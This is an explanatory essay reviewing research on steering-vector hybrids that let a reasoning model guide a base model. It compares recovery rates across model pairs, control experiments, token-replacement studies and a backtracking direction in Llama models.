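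To solve a new problem, both models process the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the base model simply writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category c, and the hybrid changes the base model's activation h to

h + α(h, c)·v_c

where v_c is the vector for that category. A small trained network computes the strength α from h. The direction of the shift is therefore fixed within each category, but its size is not. This network is also much larger than the vectors. In a model with a residual stream 1,536 numbers wide, ten vectors contain 15,360 numbers, while the network's first layer alone has 1,536 × 512, or about 786,000, weights. So the hybrid adds a low-dimensional shift to the activations, but the rule for choosing the shift is fairly complicated.

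### Results for nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They tested them on GSM8K, on 500 of the harder MATH problems, and on another 1,000 MATH problems that they had kept out of training. The table shows the average share of tokens that the hybrids steered:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH, 500 | MATH, 1,000 |
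|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement | 8.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement | 6.9% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation | 15.8% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
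| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | 17.6% | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 15.0% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 23.3% | 23.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 28.6% | 22.7% | 22.0% |

For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average. In one comparison, the base model solved 71.5% of the problems, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%, which gives

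(90.7 − 71.5) / (93.4 − 71.5) = 19.2 / 21.9 ≈ 88%

For the four models trained by imitation, the average was only about 8%, or 11% with QwQ-32B included.

The hybrids recovered less than the 76% average when the problems were harder and the models larger. On the two sets of MATH problems, the 7B and 32B hybrids recovered only 49% to 60%. Since the 76% is an average over twelve comparisons, the other eight must average between 84% and 90%.

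The hybrid steers only where the two models disagree, so the small share of steered tokens is just their rate of disagreement. It isn't evidence that a little steering has a large effect. On the other 88% to 95% of tokens, the base model would have matched the reasoning model anyway.

The prompt also affects the size of the gap between the base and reasoning models. The base models received only the question, with an instruction to answer it, so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. A better prompt might therefore close some of the gap. In the study's 2025 version, where the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the Qwen2.5-32B base model solved 92.6% of the GSM8K problems without steering, within four points of the reasoning models. Part of what the vectors restore may also be the answer's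 format. In the smallest hybrid, "Answer Declarations" accounted for about 30% of the steering.

### What changed from the first version

In the first version, released in October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported a more striking headline result, that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap between the base and reasoning models while steering 12% of the tokens. This result came from Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on the 500 MATH problems, where the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and the reasoning model 86.4%.

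The reasoning model had more influence over the text in that version because it helped determine the words as well as the vectors. At each steered token, the hybrid tried several strengths and, for smaller models, several ranges of earlier tokens to steer. It then kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. With ten strengths and five ranges, it made up to 50 attempts at a single token. The 2026 version uses the trained network to set the strength instead.

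The result for QwQ-32B was weaker in the second version. Adding it to the four imitation-trained models raises their average from about 8% to 11%, which implies that its own average is now only around 20% to 25%. The prompts and the training of the vectors also changed, so it's hard to say which change was responsible. The first version described QwQ-32B as trained by reinforcement learning, while the second describes it as trained by both reinforcement learning and imitation. The evidence on reinforcement learning now comes from the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which are all built on Qwen2.5.

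### What the controls rule out

The 2026 version includes three controls, each meant to rule out a simpler explanation. Choosing the category at random tests whether any of the trained vectors would work. Using random vectors of the same length tests whether steering in any direction is enough, and steering at random positions tests whether the position matters.

Results from *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, make the second explanation more plausible. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. At the tokens where training had substantially changed the predictions, the trained model's first choice was already among the base model's top three over 80% of the time in one version and over 90% in the other. If the base model's first choice is wrong, a random push might therefore sometimes be enough to make it write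 the right token.

The 2025 version reports results for similar controls, using QwQ-32B and the 500 MATH problems. It also had a general vector, trained on random excerpts from the reasoning model's solutions to capture their common features, such as writing in the first person.

| Steering | Correct | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
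| General vector plus randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

Random vectors and randomly chosen categories barely improved on the general vector, so using the right vector in the right place matters. In the first version's best result, the general vector alone provided 13.4 of the 21 points gained, though it represents no particular kind of reasoning step. The random vectors in this test all had length one and may have been too short to have any effect. Matching their length to that of the trained vectors avoids this problem.

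### Borrowed timing

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives a model most of its reasoning skills and post-training mainly teaches it when to use them. The hybrid supports the first claim, because the base model carries out the steps and a few vectors could not contain the arithmetic for hundreds of different problems.

But the timing comes from the reasoning model, which reads every token and determines both where to steer and with which vector. These choices can carry a lot of information. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, of which the hybrid steers 60, choosing among 15 vectors each time. The choices could encode up to

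60 × log₂ 15 ≈ 234 bits

while an answer between 0 and 999 takes only 10. It's very unlikely that the hybrid passes on answers in code, since the vectors stand for general steps such as calculating or restating the question. A milder kind of help is much more likely. If the base model is about to write a wrong number and the reasoning model disagrees, the hybrid intervenes at exactly that token.

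How much can another model's decisions add? Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, skipped the vectors and let a reasoning model write the token itself wherever it disagreed strongly with the base model. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to help a base model with only 0.6 billion. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests:

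| Model | Tokens from the 8B model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | 0% | 13.0% |
| With help at random positions | 25% | 26.4% |
| With help at the start of the solution | 25% | 25.7% |
| With help at strong disagreements | about 4% | 29.1% |
| With help at strong disagreements | about 13% | 52.4% |
| 0.6B reasoning model | 0% | 43.4% |

When the larger model supplied 13% of the tokens, the small base model did better than its own post-trained version. Some of that ability must have come from the larger model, because post-training the small model brought out less. Venhoff and colleagues' reasoning models are the same size as their base models and supply vectors instead of words, so the effect should be smaller. But a high score for the hybrid still doesn't measure what the base model can do alone.

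The base model's uncertainty about the next token seems to partly indicate where intervention would help, since the strongest disagreements tend to occur where that uncertainty is high. When Shen and colleagues used this uncertainty to choose the positions, the small model solved 65.8% of the problems with about 8% of its tokens from the 8B model. The 8B model was then needed only to generate those tokens, not to locate the positions.

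*Think small*, by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, reports that constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning match full training on mathematics. Because these vectors work without a second model, they are better evidence that the base model can manage the timing. If it can, post-training may not need to teach the timing in any detail either.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

One reason the hybrid worked so much better for models trained by reinforcement learning is that this training changes the base model's predictions less. *Sparse but Critical* compared predictions token by token on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. It tested two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning. Their predictions were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of tokens in one and more than 98% in the other. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning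 differed from the base model at many more tokens, throughout the solution.

The few tokens that reinforcement learning changes account for most of its benefit. For the more lightly changed version, inserting about 38 of the trained model's tokens into each of the base model's solutions (under 4% of the total) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. For the other version, inserting about 280 tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Conversely, replacing about 29 tokens in the first version's solutions with the base model's tokens lowered accuracy back to 8%.

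Venhoff and colleagues' own table has the same pattern. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, the hybrid steered about 12% of tokens for the model trained by reinforcement learning and about 23% for the one trained by imitation. This is the fairest comparison in the study because both cases use the same base model.

The low recovery for imitation-trained models has two possible explanations. Imitation may teach the model new ways of reasoning that no vector could bring out of the base model. Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their constant vectors also did worse as the difference between student and teacher grew. The other possibility is that the base model already has the necessary skills, and Venhoff and colleagues' vectors are bad at eliciting them.

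The vectors are questionable for several reasons. A model that imitates a teacher also picks up the teacher's style, so many of the disagreements are probably about wording, and the vectors learn to reproduce that wording too. The categories can also be crude. In the 14B hybrid, at least 99% of the steering came from two categories, restating the problem and commenting on the model's own thinking. The training solutions also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off much of the later reasoning in models that write long solutions.

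Llama-3.1-8B and its imitation-trained version, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, allow a more direct comparison. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors recovered almost none of the gap for this pair, though the hybrid steered 12% to 18% of the tokens. When Shen and colleagues instead replaced about 12% of the tokens, the base model's average accuracy rose from 4.6% to 38.0%, which recovered 55% of the gap to the reasoning model's 64.8%. Replacing about 20% recovered 84%. So the Llama base model can continue the reasoning model's line of thought once it has the right words, but in the hybrid it lacked a vector that would produce them. This favors the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because an inserted token may contain the result of a step that the base model couldn't have done.

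### A direction for backtracking

Backtracking, in which a model stops, expresses doubt about what it has written and tries another approach, is a recognizable behavior of reasoning models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) investigates where this behavior comes from, using the same pair of Llama models.

Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which the model backtracked. They then ran both the base model and the reasoning model on these solutions. For each model, they took the mean activation shortly before the backtracking began and subtracted the mean activation across the solutions. The best vectors came from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, which is usually near the start of the preceding sentence. This early position suggests that the vector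 represents something that leads to backtracking, and not just the word "Wait". The two models' vectors were fairly similar (cosine similarity 0.74).

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect in the base model. This resembles the directions for explaining by analogy, which may be present in base models without being connected to their output. Ward and colleagues conclude that post-training repurposed an existing representation.

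The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. Vectors from sentences that set up the problem or made deductions affected the reasoning model much less. Random noise did make it write "Wait" somewhat more often, perhaps because a disturbed model has more to correct. When the researchers converted the vector into token scores, words like "Wait" did not stand out, so the vector doesn't work by directly raising their probability.

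What the direction represents is still unclear. It is active in much of the reasoning model's text, including many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models.

The researchers measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", and the negative result for the base model depends on that choice. The measure works reasonably well in the reasoning model, where they judged about 83% of the flagged sentences to be real backtracking. But a base model that corrected itself in the style of a textbook, without using those words, would score zero.

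Steering can make at least one base model check its work. In an example from Venhoff and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-32B hybrid had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1. It first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried other values and found the correct answer, 17. Without steering, the base model got the problem wrong. But Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to change the base model's output, while Ward and colleagues extracted theirs from activations. The hybrid also used the reasoning model to detect when something was wrong. Training a backtracking vector in the Llama base model, and adding it without a second model's help, would show whether the base model lacks the connection or only needs a different vector.
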